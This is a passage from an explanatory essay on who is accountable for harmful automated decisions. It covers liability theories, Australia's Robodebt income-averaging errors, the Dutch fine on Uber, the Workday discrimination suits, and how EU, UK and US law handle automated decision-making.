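The last barrier is ownership without liability. Companies claim software as their property, refuse to let auditors inspect it because it is a trade secret, and disclaim responsibility for harm in licence agreements. Some also blame the user. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people such as pilots and maintenance workers a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

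Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for harms that many people contributed to. Whoever is best placed to prevent such a harm must compensate the victims, even if nobody can prove a fault. A hospital patient wouldn't have to work out which of five companies had made the mistake. The rule gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but a company could treat the claims as a business expense and never explain what went wrong. Cooper and colleagues accept that paying compensation isn't the same as answering for what one did.

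They also dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it assigns accountability to the program rather than to its owners and developers. O'Neil used the phrase in the title of her essay, though she clearly wants people to be accountable too.

### Whether designers take on responsibility

Martin (2017), in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, gives nearly the opposite answer to Matthias. Martin argues that a company that develops an algorithm is responsible for the values it builds into it and for how much of the resulting decision it leaves to people. If the company designs the algorithm so that nobody who uses it can take responsibility for the decision, the company should answer for the ethical consequences.

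Matthias excuses programmers who can't control what their machine learns, whereas Martin is concerned with users who lose control because of a program's design. Both arguments could apply to the same program. But if a company knows it can't predict how a program will behave and also prevents anyone else from intervening, Martin's argument seems stronger, because the company could have left a person able to stop the program, or not sold it.

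According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin also argues that a company willingly takes on this obligation when it sells a program for a particular purpose. A company that sells risk scores to courts has to understand what matters in a court's decision. The argument applies well to the program that ranked patients by their expected medical costs. If its maker sold it to hospitals for choosing patients who needed extra care, the maker could not defend it by pointing out that it predicted costs accurately.

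Responsibility is harder to assign for uses that the seller never intended. One question in the encyclopedia is whether phone manufacturers should have foreseen that people would use their products in roadside bombs. Buyers are also responsible for their own choices. A bank that buys an accurate credit score and sets a cruel threshold can't pass the blame to the company that supplied the score. Any responsibility the developer has doesn't reduce the bank's, because responsibility doesn't have to be divided into shares of a fixed total.

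### Data scientists as translators

In her essay for Cato Unbound, O'Neil proposes that data scientists translate society's ethical decisions into code. She says they should make the trade-offs clear to everyone, then build monitors that track the program's errors and how those errors affect different groups. She doesn't claim the right to make the ethical decisions herself, and she doesn't want "a lone Facebook engineer" to make them either. She warns that if technologists wrote the rules alone, a machine might allocate donated organs to the people who made the most money on the stock market.

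She expects companies to resist because monitoring costs money and avoiding discrimination usually reduces profits. A company that did both voluntarily would be at a disadvantage, so she wants laws that apply to all companies.

One objection is that a translator must also make choices. Suppose a city council decides to give places on a job-training course to the people who would benefit most. One applicant has an 80% chance of finding work without the course and an 85% chance with it. Another has a 20% chance without it and a 50% chance with it. The first applicant gets the place if the algorithm ranks people by their chance of a job after the course, but the second gets it if the algorithm ranks them by how much the course improves their chances. A data scientist could defend either version as a translation of "benefit most", and the council may not have noticed that its instruction was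 ambiguous.

O'Neil could say that the data scientist should go back and ask the council. That works for this example, and it is a good reason to publish the trade-offs. But a project involves hundreds of small decisions, such as what to do with incomplete records, and the council can't vote on all of them. The data scientist has to decide which ones matter enough to raise, which is partly an ethical judgement.

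A program that does exactly what was assigned can still be dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who was assigned to make an X-ray device move up or down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The program did this correctly, but the programmer hadn't considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one to death. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn concludes that programmers have a duty to think about how people will use their work, whatever the assignment says.

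Instructions also usually come from employers and governments rather than from society, and governments can ask for something unjust or even illegal. O'Neil's proposal would have been little help to Australians if the translator had simply done what the government wanted.

### How income averaging created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Its software, which used no machine learning, compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had told the welfare agency each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't produce evidence such as payslips, the agency could spread the employer's figure evenly over the whole period, often a year, and calculate a debt from the average.

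Suppose a woman spends half the year out of work and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

| | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$550 | A$0 |
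| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | A$125 | Not claimed |

She reported everything correctly and received the right amount. But averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed, which would have entitled her to only A$125. The agency therefore calculates that it overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,525. Her annual income of A$26,000 is accurate, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight.

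O'Neil already cited the scheme as a warning in 2017. She wrote in Cato Unbound that the government had optimised it for savings "with little regard to the human toll of errors", and that the number of letters had risen more than tenfold.

The people who made the important choices are fairly easy to identify. Ministers and senior officials wanted to recover money. Officials chose the annual tax data and the averaging method, and decided that the agency would assume a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. This left recipients to correct errors, which could mean finding payslips from several years before. Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and from 2017 some won. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, but continued to use averaging on everyone else.

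A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind was not consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The Commission criticised ministers and officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred people for possible civil or criminal action.

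The public paid most of the cost. In 2021, a federal judge approved a settlement after finding that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Many people had a hand in Robodebt, but it had no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because anyone who tried the formula on a person with irregular earnings could have seen what it would do. The scheme did change who had discretion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research on how automation moves decisions from "street-level" officials, who meet the public, to managers and computer experts, who don't. A welfare officer who met the woman in the example might have noticed that she had been out of work for half the year, but the people who chose the formula never met her.

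### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because the company's software had blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement in incidents from 2018 to 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

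Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked them if their ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could no longer earn money through Uber. CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that these decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch data protection authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Drivers who don't know that software blocked them can't easily argue that it made a mistake.

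Uber disputes this and has appealed. It says a person was always involved in permanent deactivations and drivers could challenge them, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The company also says it blocked only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the practices affected. A spokesperson calls the fine disproportionate in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

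Uber made nearly all the choices in this case. It used customer ratings as a proxy for good service, set the minimum rating and connected the result directly to drivers' accounts. The authority's findings concern only that direct connection and what Uber told its drivers. It did not find that the minimum was too high or that ratings were a poor measure. Customers might mark a driver down because of his accent, for instance, and a manager who checked only his average before blocking him would not discover that. If the manager's check counted as real human involvement, Uber could use the same ratings and minimum without breaking this particular rule.

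The company, rather than any manager, has to answer for the violations. An administrative fine goes to the state, so drivers who lost income would have to claim compensation separately.

### The suits against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) reports Derek Mobley's complaint that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. He first brought the claim in a federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says the software discriminates on all three grounds. He says one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

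Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the Uber case because two organisations share the decision. An employer writes the job requirements and chooses which of Workday's tools to use, while Workday builds the tools that compare applicants with those requirements. Workday denies discriminating and says that its customers control their own hiring. Mobley can't see which of them caused a rejection. If a hundred employers use the same tool, each may see only one rejected applicant, and only Workday can see the pattern.

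In July 2024, the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that a company that takes over the job of rejecting applicants for employers can be liable under discrimination law, whether it uses people or software. This is close to Martin's argument, although the judge reached it through agency law. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

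The two rulings matter mainly because they reject the idea that a supplier is too far from the final decision to answer for it. Neither decided whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, the applicants will need evidence about how the tools treated people with similar qualifications, and much of that evidence belongs to Workday and its customers.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess a person's behaviour.

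Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the outcome. Regulators have said that human involvement must be meaningful, so the article still applies if an official approves every score without thinking.

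Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made these duties harder to avoid. In 2023, the court decided that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company that supplies a probability may therefore have to answer for the decision too, which limits the legal use of Jeffrey's idea that one person can report a probability and leave the decision to another. In 2025, the court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. They can't refuse simply by citing a trade secret, but must let an authority or a court consider the claim.

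Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Since February 2026, it has allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for programs it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must check their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these programs. European standards bodies have also been drafting a technical standard on managing bias. A standard can require developers to measure and report unequal errors, but Chouldechova's theorem means it can't require every reasonable measure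 of fairness to come out equal.

The EU AI Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a formula like Robodebt's, even though that formula did more damage than many machine-learning programs. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exception, because whether it applies depends on how the decision affects people, not on how the program works.

The United States has no general federal right to human review of an automated decision, but older laws apply in particular fields. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and employment law forbids discrimination whether or not the employer uses software. An applicant can sometimes win without proving a motive, by showing that a practice excludes a protected group without adequate justification. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases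 low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to private suits like Mobley's. States have begun to add their own rules, including California, whose duties for automated decisions begin in January 2027, as Rijo notes.

The difference affects what a wronged person has to prove. A European driver can complain that no human was involved, without showing that the decision was mistaken or biased. An American applicant usually has to show discrimination or some other specific violation, often before seeing how the program works.

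### What review, explanation, audits and appeals can uncover

A human reviewer is most useful for finding errors in the facts of a single case. Someone who compared the Australian woman's payslips with her benefit claims would have found that she owed nothing. But the reviewer needs information that the program didn't use, enough time to consider it and the power to change the result. An official who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

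People also defer to machines. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes, which had an advanced system for tracking targets, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains didn't speak up because they assumed the Vincennes had better information. Reviewers who do overrule a program are sometimes wrong, as the study of judges who overrode an algorithm found. A reviewer whose job is to check whether a driver's rating is below the minimum also has no reason to ask who chose the minimum.

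An explanation can reveal which facts a program used and how it used them. If the Australian agency had told the woman that it assumed she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, she would have spotted the mistake at once. Explanations are less useful for detecting discrimination. A rejected applicant may learn that the program gave her a low score for experience without learning that it gave a man with the same experience a higher one.

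Audits are better at finding such patterns because they compare many people. They can also expose a bad proxy if the auditor has another measure of what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' health records, so they could show that medical spending was a poor guide to need. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of a program's development instead of only the finished product, which would make it easier to discover whose decision caused a problem. A program that passes an audit in January may still treat people differently by June, and O'Neil's monitors would help detect such changes.

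An appeal can in principle challenge anything, including whether the organisation had any right to use the program, but it depends on people who know they have a case and can afford to pursue it, and it may help only them. The Australians who won at the tribunal had their own debts cancelled, but the department kept using the formula. The government stopped averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in a federal court test case that such a debt was invalid. An appeal can correct the method as well as the individual result only if somebody is obliged to look for others affected by the same mistake.

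All four safeguards usually take effect after the organisation has decided what the program is for. People who object to that goal need a say before anyone builds the program. Amsterdam gave welfare recipients that opportunity with Smart Check, but went ahead with the pilot even though they opposed the whole project.
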